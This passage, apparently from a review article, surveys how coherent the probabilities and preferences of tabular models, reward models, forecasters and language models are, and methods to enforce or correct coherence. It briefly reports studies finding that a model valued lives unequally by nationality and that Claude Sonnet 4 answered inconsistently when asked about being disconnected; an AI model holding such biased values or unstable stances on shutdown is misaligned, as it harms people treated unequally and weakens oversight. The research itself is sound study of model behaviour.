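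A small example shows why this approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose half of the artificial tables record tosses of a fair coin and half record tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The first toss is heads in (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 70% of tables, and the first two are both heads in (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 53%. So when the first toss is heads, the second is also heads about 76% of the time (0.53/0.70). A network that learns to predict the second toss well will output about 0.76 after seeing heads, as Bayes' rule does.

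TabPFN's main rivals are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. According to its developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), networks like TabPFN have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. An independent comparison, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest tree method, on 13 of 14 data sets for predicting defaults and 6 of 7 for predicting the size of losses. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the tree method XGBoost scores higher than TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759), though lower on a diabetes data set (0.828 to 0.842).

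These results show that approximate Bayesian prediction can be very accurate, but they don't measure how much performance a model loses by guaranteeing coherence. A tree model trained separately for each column isn't guaranteed to be consistent either.

Hassan and colleagues compared a transformer with explicit Bayesian inference on 30 data sets in which people judged where sounds and lights came from. Both methods estimated how well two theories of perception explained all 400 responses in each data set. Explicit inference needed 20 runs of an approximation algorithm for every data set and theory. The transformer, trained on about 1.5 million simulated data sets, came within about 3 nats of the explicit answer when it used earlier responses to predict each new one, but was off by 87 nats when it predicted each response independently. The errors in the difference between the two theories'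 scores, which determines which theory to prefer, were 2.4 and 36 nats respectively. The explicit answer was itself an estimate, so small differences from it may not be the transformer's errors.

### Where TabPFN contradicts itself

TabPFN guarantees some simple forms of consistency. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that version 2 ignores row order by construction, but not column order or class numbering. A similar model, Mitra, also ignores column order. Renumbering the classes changed Mitra's probabilities by up to 18 to 20 percentage points on an average data set, but its top choice stayed the same about 96% of the time. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) shows that the original TabPFN's predictions also depend on class numbering and introduces an architecture that removes this dependence.

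It is harder to guarantee that a model's answers to different questions agree. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with wine. Suppose a model that isn't given a bottle's color estimates a 30% chance of a high rating, and a 50% chance each that the wine is red or white. Given that the wine is red, it estimates an 80% chance of a high rating, and given that it is white, 60%. The average of these two estimates is 70%, which contradicts the model's original estimate of 30%.

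They tested six models on ten classification data sets and found contradictions of this kind in every model on every data set. For TabPFN-3, the average gap ranged from 0.006 to 0.051, where 0.05 means that the two answers differ by five percentage points on some event. As with the force errors in the physics experiments, a small average did not rule out large errors in single cases. On the wine data, the average gap was 0.02 and the largest was 0.66.

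A stricter test predicts two columns in both orders and compares the joint distributions. The gaps were larger on this test, and larger still for numerical columns. With TabPFN version 2, they averaged between 0.13 and 0.22 on seven data sets. An analyst who uses such a model to generate artificial records will get different relationships between columns depending on the order in which the model generates them. An analyst with a missing entry will also get different predictions depending on whether they fill it in or delete the column.

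Some of this may not be incoherence. When Klötergens and colleagues ask about a wine without its color, they also remove the color column from the examples, because the models cannot use a column that is absent from the new row. The two predictions therefore rest on slightly different evidence and could differ even under exact Bayesian inference. However, the true distribution passes both tests, so a failure proves that at least one of the model's predictions is wrong, and the size of the gap sets a minimum on the error.

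Klötergens and colleagues found no strong correlation between accuracy and consistency across all the models and data sets, although the most consistent classifier, TabFM, was also the most accurate on a standard benchmark. TabDPT was among the less consistent models when tested on whether the two orders agree, even though it had learned to predict each column from the others, which might be expected to help. Klötergens and colleagues suggest penalizing contradictions during training or building an architecture that rules them out, but they leave open whether such an architecture would limit what a model can represent.

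A coherent forecaster's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. TabPFN does not guarantee this. One partial solution, used by Nagler and Rügamer (2025) in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, is to take only the first prediction from TabPFN and then switch to a statistical update. *TabMGP* (2025) explains that updates of this type satisfy the property exactly, but it uses TabPFN throughout and accepts that the predictions deviate from the property.

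### Rankings and cycles

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a score r, and the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), as *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) sets out. The odds that A beats B are then e^(r_A − r_B). Multiplying the odds around a cycle gives

e^(r_A − r_B) × e^(r_B − r_C) × e^(r_C − r_A) = e⁰ = 1

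If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3 for each pair. The model must then give A odds of 49/9 against C, a probability of about 84%. It cannot represent a cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time, because it requires the odds around a cycle to multiply to 1, and these multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7. Any ranking of the three options gets at least one comparison in the cycle backwards, so on average it correctly predicts at most 57% of individual judgments, compared with 70% for a model that can represent the cycle.

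*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces each option's single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each option is an arrow on a flat surface, and A's advantage over B depends on the lengths of their arrows and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each option has an advantage of 0.87 over the next and beats it about 70% of the time. The model loses only the guarantee of transitivity. The chances of A beating B and of B beating A are still guaranteed to sum to one, because swapping A and B reverses the sign of the advantage.

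On data sets of cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, and far more accurate than Bradley-Terry. It was tested on new comparisons from the same data sets it was trained on, so the result shows that the model can learn cycles but doesn't show that cycles are common. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) finds that Bradley-Terry describes a simple game poorly because the game is not transitive.

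Huang and colleagues reported a gain of only about 1% from representing cycles on RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark. Most of its questions ask for the one good answer among four, and a single score can always put the right answer first. Much of the gain may therefore come from a more flexible model during training rather than from cycles among the test answers.

### Are cycles signal or noise?

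Careless judgments produce cycles too. If labelers compare three equally good answers in pairs and choose at random, the three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes. Two are cycles, so on average a quarter of these triples will look cyclic even though nobody has a cyclic preference. A large number of cycles in a data set is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences by itself.

Repeated judgments of the same three options can show whether a cycle comes from random error or from a real cyclic preference. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the errors are independent, both directions of a cycle are equally likely. With transitive preferences of 70%, 70% and 84%, each direction has a probability of about 0.076. If the preferences are really cyclic, with each option preferred to the next 70% of the time, one direction has a probability of 0.343 and the other 0.027. A model can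 use a cycle that keeps running in the same direction to predict new judgments.

Psychologists disagree about how often individuals have cyclic preferences. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles form cycles. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that the data from many such studies are also consistent with preferences that vary but are transitive at any one moment.

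Reward models usually learn from many people's judgments, so a preference cycle may exist only in the majority vote. Such a cycle is useful information for a model that predicts majority votes, but it is not evidence that any labeler is incoherent. Other applications have no true cycles. When a program compares delivery routes by length, for example, every preference comes from a number, so a model that gives each route a single score can represent all the true preferences.

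### Forecasts that add up

Retailers and governments need forecasts at several levels, such as regional and national sales. These forecasts are coherent if each total equals the sum of its parts. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 40 units in the north, 70 in the south and 100 nationally. The regional managers will order 110 units in total, while the national office plans for 100. If the company also used these forecasts as prices for contracts on sales, it would face a sure loss of 10.

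The simplest way to guarantee that regional forecasts add up to the total is to forecast only the regions and sum them. Another way is to forecast the total and divide it among the regions. *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) uses a neural network for this second approach, and represents uncertainty about the regions' shares with a distribution in which the shares always sum to one.

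Forecasters can also predict every level separately and then move the forecasts to the nearest set that adds up. In the example, the regional forecasts add up to 10 more than the forecast total, so this reconciliation lowers each region by 3.3, to 36.7 and 66.7, and raises the total by the same amount, to 103.3. If actual sales are 38 and 64, for a total of 102, the sum of squared errors falls from 44 to 10.7.

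That reduction of 33.3 is the same whatever the sales turn out to be. The real figures must add up, so moving the forecasts straight toward the set of coherent figures always brings them closer to the truth, for the same geometric reason as in Predd and colleagues' theorem about probabilities. The guarantee applies only to the combined error. Individual forecasts can get worse, as the one for the north would if sales there were exactly 40, as originally forecast.

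Rangapuram and colleagues made this correction part of a neural network in 2021. Their network draws possible values for every series, adjusts each draw so that it adds up, and learns from the error of the adjusted values. It can therefore learn forecasts that work well after the adjustment, whereas the two-stage method ignores the adjustment during training. *CLOVER* (2023), which proposes a later network of this type, says that such end-to-end models are generally more accurate than two-stage ones. Both methods produce forecasts that add up, so this comparison supports including the constraint in training but doesn't measure how a coherent network compares with an unconstrained one. The geometric argument partly addresses that comparison by showing that the finished forecasts of any unconstrained network can be made coherent with a lower combined squared error.

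Computation can be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Large retailers have hundreds of thousands of sales series to forecast, and *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2026) argues that end-to-end neural networks scale poorly to that size or need specialized hardware and engineering. The paper's method directly forecasts only about 0.3% of the series, all of them totals, because totals are smoother than the sales of a single product in a single shop. It then divides these forecasts among the individual products and adds those up to get every other level. It handled about 300,000 series in twenty minutes on an ordinary laptop. The constraint that the series must add up saves work here, because the method doesn't need a separate forecasting model for each one.

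The rule is exact only when the total is defined as the sum of its parts. If a statistics agency estimates national output separately from regional output, the published regional figures may not add up to the national one, and a network whose predictions are forced to add up will then predict those figures less well.

### When the guarantee helped or hurt

The constraints did best where they were true by definition and a simple calculation could enforce them. When they did worse than the alternatives, it was usually because the data did not fit an added assumption or because the design was harder to train or run.

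| Guarantee | Outcome | Features of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts add up, after reconciliation | Helped: lower combined squared error | True by definition; easy to calculate |
| Forecasts add up, by dividing totals | Helped with speed | True by definition; reduces the number of series to model |
| Consistent joint predictions from a Gaussian, brain recordings | Cost almost no accuracy, but slower to train | Gaussian assumption fits well enough |
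| The same, sawtooth curves | Hurt | Gaussian assumption is false |
| Consistent joint predictions from a hidden variable | Hurt slightly on sawtooth curves and badly on brain recordings | Flexible, but training is approximate |
| Past observations in any order, small transformers | Cost no accuracy at familiar lengths; hurt at longer ones and needed more computation | True of the data, but only part of exchangeability; prevents reuse of earlier work |
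| Transitive preferences, ordinary reward benchmark | Cost about 1% | Test questions rarely require cycles |
| Transitive preferences, cyclic data | Hurt badly | False of the data |
| Agreement between predictions for different table columns | Unknown: the leading models lack it | True of any single distribution, but hard to build in |

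## How coherent current language models are without a guarantee

Klötergens and colleagues checked table models by comparing their answers to related questions. Researchers test chatbots in a similar way, by asking for the probabilities of related statements in separate conversations and checking whether the answers are consistent. If training alone makes a model's answers almost consistent, an architecture that enforces coherence has little left to correct, and even a small loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit of the guarantee.

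### An early baseline

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather in England on a random day in 2025. Separate prompts asked for the probability of each event and of combinations like "A or B". The researchers then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero, for example:

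P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

"A or B" happens either when A happens or when B happens without A, so its probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. All four models broke rules like this one, and their errors followed the same pattern as people's. When a rule was written as a sum that should equal zero, the models' estimates tended to give a total above zero if the sum had more positive terms than negative ones.

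One explanation for this incoherence is that each answer is too close to 0.5. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for "A or B". These are coherent because the first two add up to the third. If each answer moves a fifth of the way toward 0.5, the model outputs 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the first two now exceed the third by 0.10. The same shift cancels out in P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), because two terms are added and two are subtracted, so a test that used only this sum would miss the incoherence.

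Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave like a Bayesian reasoner who combines a few imagined samples with a prior centered on 0.5, although a theory of random noise fits the answers about as well. In both the GPT and LLaMA families, the larger model had smaller errors on average.

### Checking an answer against its parts

In October 2026, Potash tested seven much newer models on the law of total probability:

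P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is a statement, and z stands for the possible states of something that the model must infer from evidence. In one item, the question is whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful news sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives each source's track record. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. From the evidence, the Gazette has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closing is therefore

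0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The model answers five separate prompts, one for each number on the left and one for the overall chance. No prompt includes its earlier answers, so nothing forces the direct answer to match the sum.

Potash calls the mismatch the residual and measures it in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). If a model's direct answer is 0.35 but its other answers imply 0.307, the log-odds are −0.62 and −0.81, and the residual is about 0.2. On this scale, the difference between 1% and 2% is about as large as the difference between 33% and 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

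Other items ask about machine faults, the effects of changing how a battery is charged, and claims that take several facts to verify. The claims come from the HoVer data set, with invented names so that models cannot answer from memory. Most items have one version that states every probability and another that uses words such as "usually". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the main results cover 90 items.

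| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

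The best two models were therefore within about two percentage points of coherence, on average. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

### Unstable answers and lasting contradictions

The last two columns separate two causes of a mismatch. Suppose three wordings of a question give residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The answers are unstable, but the residuals average to zero, so a user could remove most of the mismatch by averaging the answers to several wordings. If all three wordings give 0.3, averaging will not help. Potash used three wordings for a subset of items and estimated how much of the mismatch remained after allowing for the variation between wordings.

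GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while Gemini's scatter just as widely around values other than zero. Potash detected persistent contradictions in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, to a small degree, GPT. Opus has the lowest estimate of persistent contradictions, but its 95% interval extends to 0.14, which does not rule them out.

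A fixed correction would not remove these contradictions because they differ from item to item. Haiku's direct answers exceeded its sums by an average of 0.14, and Gemini's fell short by an average of 0.11, but these average differences explain only a small part of the persistent residual. Sampling more answers will not remove the errors either, which matters for any system that builds conclusions out of many separate judgments, as the one proposed by Bengio and colleagues would.

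### Verbal evidence and several steps

The average residual also depends heavily on the kind of question. The table gives Potash's figures for five of the models on two kinds of question.

| Items | GPT | Opus | DeepSeek | Gemini | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, probabilities stated | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Machine faults, described in words | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
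| Multi-step claims, probabilities stated | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Multi-step claims, described in words | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.307 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

All the models do almost perfectly on short items that state every number, which require only calculation. When the model has to identify one of three faults, turning words into numbers adds only a little inconsistency. The large residuals appear when a claim depends on several linked facts, especially if the evidence is verbal. Haiku's residual of 0.80 corresponds to the gap between 50% and 69%. Most questions people ask a chatbot are probably more like those in the bottom row than those in the top row.

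Larger residuals also went with larger errors. Every item has a correct answer, so Potash could measure accuracy separately. Grok's direct answer was off by 1.15 on average when it differed from the sum by more than 0.5, and by 0.24 when the difference was 0.1 or less. Across the seven models, the error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on the inconsistent items. This is partly unavoidable because, as with the table models, a large gap implies a large error somewhere. But a user can calculate the residual without knowing the correct answer, so it is a practical warning sign.

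It is less useful for finding the right answer. A developer could guarantee agreement by always using the sum instead of the model's direct answer. Over all items, however, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Using the sum reduced the average error for just three models, by at most 0.07. These results are consistent with Predd and colleagues' theorem, under which some coherent set of numbers is more accurate, but not necessarily this one.

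The study has one author, and its estimates of persistent contradictions come from only 57 items. The models ran at different reasoning settings, with Grok on low, DeepSeek and GLM on high, and the others on medium. The broad difference between the best and worst models is well supported, but the order of those in the middle is not.

### Coherence through overconfidence

A low score can also reflect certainty rather than knowledge, as with Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecaster. Dragonevskiy found signs of this in small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Within one question format, a bookmaker betting against Qwen2.5-7B could guarantee a median profit of 0.0001 per unit staked, compared with 0.024 against the 1.5-billion-parameter version. But the 7B model gave probabilities very close to 0 or 1 on most questions, including those about fictional people and places. SmolLM3, from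 a different family, was confident mainly about real facts.

The contradictions in the 7B model appeared when Dragonevskiy compared yes-or-no questions in Russian with true-or-false questions in English. The average guaranteed profit was then 0.064, and the profit was above 0.25 on 13% of statements. For bets on negated and paraphrased statements, the median profit was zero for capital cities but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. The maximum is 0.5, which a bookmaker can get from a model that is certain of both a statement and its negation.

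These measurements are easy to get wrong. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because the label for one Cyrillic answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the model's answers. A contradiction found by reading answer probabilities may come from the testing software, so researchers should check it before attributing it to the model.

### Exact and approximate coherence

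Researchers can also measure a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of its answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained small classifiers called probes on the activity of 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each statement, a probe estimates the probability that the model treats it as true, false or neither. The researchers also probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" and tested whether the probabilities for x, P and the conditional could come from one joint distribution.

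In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. But the violations were usually small. The median change needed to make a pair coherent was 0.015 per probability for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines, and 0.062 for the definitions of words. The size of the violations is more informative about the models than the share of exactly coherent pairs, because even a violation of 0.0001 counts as a failure of exact coherence.

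The probes add their own errors, and one alternative probe produced larger violations. The test also uses a three-valued logic in which "Given x, P" cannot be more probable than P alone, whereas in ordinary conditional probability, learning x can make P more likely. These distances are therefore not comparable with Potash's residuals.

Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in stability, meaning how well a belief holds up when the model considers its other beliefs. If a model finds "Oslo is in Norway" very likely but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its correct belief is fragile. They compared beliefs of equal probability by having a simulated user dispute them. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the effect was statistically clear in only 11. This suggests that conflicts between a model's beliefs may affect how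 it behaves in conversation, even when the beliefs being disputed are equally probable.

### Coherent rankings of outcomes

The best-known evidence on preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

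They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the choices well, no single ranking lies behind them.

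The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU scores. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates. This is the preference counterpart of Potash's test, because the value of the whole should match the weighted average of its parts.

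The method makes some contradictions hard to see. A model that always picks option A will choose the parrot in one order and the property rights in the other. Averaging the two results gives a 50% preference, which looks like indifference. This probably affects the largest models least, since Mazeika and colleagues found them more decisive across both orders.

Forcing a choice can also create a preference. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared answer scales with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o again ranked countries without that option, but consistently valued lives equally when it was available. Equal valuation is also a coherent preference, so the criticism is mainly about which values the model has. But if adding an answer option changes the ranking, the model's choices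 across the two formats do not fit one utility function, even if the choices within each format do.

### From choices to amounts and actions

The result for forced choices also holds in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. Even for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the accuracy was 93.6%.

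They then tested whether these preferences influence anything else. A model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, after they promised it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promise. The panel chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognize it.

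A consistent ranking of outcomes in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model pursues those outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found a link in a simpler setting, where the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these were still questions about preferences, while Zhou and Ackerman looked at the quality of models' work on unrelated tasks.

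A model can also rank options consistently but give contradictory estimates of how much better one is than another. Some developers use a language model to estimate how much a user would pay for various items, then build an assistant that acts on the estimates. Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 50 for a chair, but would pay 35 to swap the lamp for the chair. Both the separate prices and the swap price rank the chair above the lamp, so a test for cycles finds no problem. But the separate prices imply that the swap is worth only 20 dollars. An assistant willing to buy and sell at these prices could buy the lamp for 30 dollars, pay 35 to swap it for the chair, and sell the chair for 50, losing 15 dollars.

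Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested for such mismatches in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' judgments. This is compatible with the good results for rankings, because it is much easier to get the order right than to make the amounts add up. The order may be enough for an assistant that only picks the best of several options, but one that negotiates prices also needs the amounts.

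### Longer reasoning and longer tasks

Potash found no sign that reasoning before answering helps models catch their own contradictions. GPT and Opus, the most coherent models, used only 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Because these models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning did not produce more or less coherent answers. With 83 such comparisons per model, the test could have missed a modest effect.

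On longer tasks, a different kind of inconsistency seems to grow. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, but one whose wrong answers change between attempts also has variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It measures disagreement between repeated attempts at one task, whereas Potash's residual measures disagreement between answers to related questions. A model that always gives the same contradictory answers to related questions therefore has no variance.

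The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, across science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt. Difficulty could explain the pattern, since longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts longer than the median still had a higher variance share than shorter ones, although they succeeded about as often.

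Extra reasoning does not necessarily cause the inconsistency, since the variance share fell slightly when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. A model may instead produce longer reasoning because it is already failing at the task. Combining several attempts also reduced the variance share, and it would reduce the rewording noise in Potash's study too. But an agent cannot average over its attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

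### Does scale make models more coherent?

Most of these studies have some evidence on whether larger models are more coherent, and the results are mixed. Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models that Potash tested, had a mean residual three times that of Opus. LLaMA 2 broke fewer rules with 70 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles were rarer in larger models. But in Dragonevskiy's comparison of question formats, the average guaranteed profit against Qwen2.5 was 0.151 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 at 3 billion and 0.064 at 7 billion. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and the stability of beliefs.

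As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the variance share of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. This share can rise even when a model becomes more consistent, meaning its variance falls. If the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variance from 0.20 to 0.07, the variance share rises from 50% to 70%. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models did make fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

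Comparisons between companies' models are even weaker evidence about scale. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in training data, in the feedback their developers used, and in how they were set up to reason, so the effect of size cannot be isolated by comparing their residuals. Later training can make a difference even when size stays the same. Dies and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and found more stable beliefs afterward in most cases. To isolate scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same later training, and ask them the same questions. The LLaMA and Qwen comparisons come closest, but they cover models far smaller or older than the current leaders.

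### Averages and worst cases

As on the wine data, a model can have a low average residual and still have some large ones. DeepSeek's median residual was 0.013, yet it had one of the larger persistent residuals because it was consistently wrong on a few items. On a battery question, it correctly gave every number needed to calculate the effect of slow charging. Together, those numbers imply a 60.5% chance that a battery keeps its capacity. Its direct answer was 67.35%, which is the share that kept their capacity among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. On the other causal questions, its direct answers matched its own calculations almost exactly.

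The size of the sample also limits what a clean result can prove. If 90 randomly chosen questions revealed no serious contradiction, the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million questions without a failure, and it would apply only to questions like those in the sample. Potash left out items whose true probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, because coherence would be too easy to achieve on them, so we can learn little about rare disasters from the results. Each test also involves only a handful of statements, and would miss a contradiction spread over a hundred of them, like the one among the voters in a circle.

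A trader looking for a sure profit against Qwen2.5-7B would pick the questions where its answers are least coherent, skipping capital cities and betting on rivers. A program that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest predicted value can exploit incoherence by accident, because it tends to select plans whose value the model has overestimated. For these uses, the contradictions that matter are the ones a search would find, so a language model's good average coherence offers no protection. A softmax over a fixed list of outcomes rules out one kind of contradiction, because its probabilities always sum to one.

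## Training and correcting models toward coherence

Developers can also reduce a language model's contradictions without changing its architecture, by correcting its answers after it gives them or by penalizing contradictions during training. Both methods start from an unconstrained model with all its accuracy and range, so the question is how much computation the extra consistency takes and whether it improves the answers.

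### Moving to the nearest coherent answers

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) provides the theoretical case for correction by proving that for any incoherent set of probabilities, a more accurate coherent set exists. When accuracy is measured by the sum of squared errors, called the Brier score, the proof is geometric.

We can plot the earlier answers of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain as the point (0.6, 0.6). Coherent pairs sum to one, so they lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the two ends of that line are the two ways things can turn out. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. Pythagoras' theorem then gives, for either end,

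0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50

The left side is the Brier score of the original answers, which is the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to that end. The 0.50 is the Brier score of the corrected answers. The difference, 0.02, is the squared distance the correction moved them.

The gain can also be larger than the squared distance moved. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it, as if "rain and strong wind" were more likely than "rain". The nearest coherent answers are 0.75 and 0.75, a squared distance of 0.08. The score falls by that amount if there is rain and strong wind (from 0.205 to 0.125) or no rain (from 1.205 to 1.125). If there is rain without strong wind, it falls by 0.48 (from 1.105 to 0.625).

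The theorem covers every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report exactly what they believe. The absolute difference between probability and truth is not proper, because someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper rule has its own measure of distance, so the nearest coherent answers can depend on the rule.

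So coherence by itself doesn't reduce accuracy, but finding the correction can be hard. Somebody has to identify the related statements, ask the model about each one and work out the nearest coherent set. That is trivial for a statement and its negation, but for large sets of statements even checking coherence is NP-complete.

As with the reconciled sales forecasts, the theorem's guarantee covers only the total error, so a user who asks about one statement can get a worse answer.

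### Correcting answers after the model gives them

ConCoRD, an early system of this kind, works on short answers instead of probabilities. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues built it for models that would answer yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" (*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, 2022).

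ConCoRD does not change the original model but adds two components. A second network compares candidate answers in pairs and estimates whether one implies or contradicts the other. A solver then picks the combination of answers that best balances the original model's confidence against these relations. In one of the paper's examples, the model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. The second network detects the conflict, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

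On simple facts, such as whether a lion can drink liquids, ConCoRD raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.83 to 0.91 for one model and from 0.86 to 0.93 for a larger one. It changed 1,000 of the larger model's answers, 277 of them from right to wrong. On questions about images, it raised the accuracy of two models by 5 and 2 percentage points.

The solver took less than 4 milliseconds per question on these facts, so most of the added computation comes from comparing answers. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs, and the second network may have to process each pair in both orders.

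Mitchell and colleagues also tried replacing the estimated relations with ones people had collected by hand. The smaller model's answers became slightly more consistent (0.934 against 0.920) but clearly less accurate (0.86 against 0.91). Evidently, enforcing more of the logic doesn't guarantee better answers, even when the logic is mostly right.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a language model's probabilities. Given a forecasting question, it generates logically related questions and asks the model (GPT-4o-mini in the paper) for the probability of the original and of each related question. It then adjusts these probabilities until they are consistent with each other and returns the adjusted answer to the original question.

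The table gives results after four rounds of correction with different rules. "Expected evidence" is the law of total probability, which Potash used to test newer models. Violations measure a trader's guaranteed profit. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, for example, gives a violation of 0.01. The Brier score here is an average per question, so answering 0.5 to everything would score 0.25.

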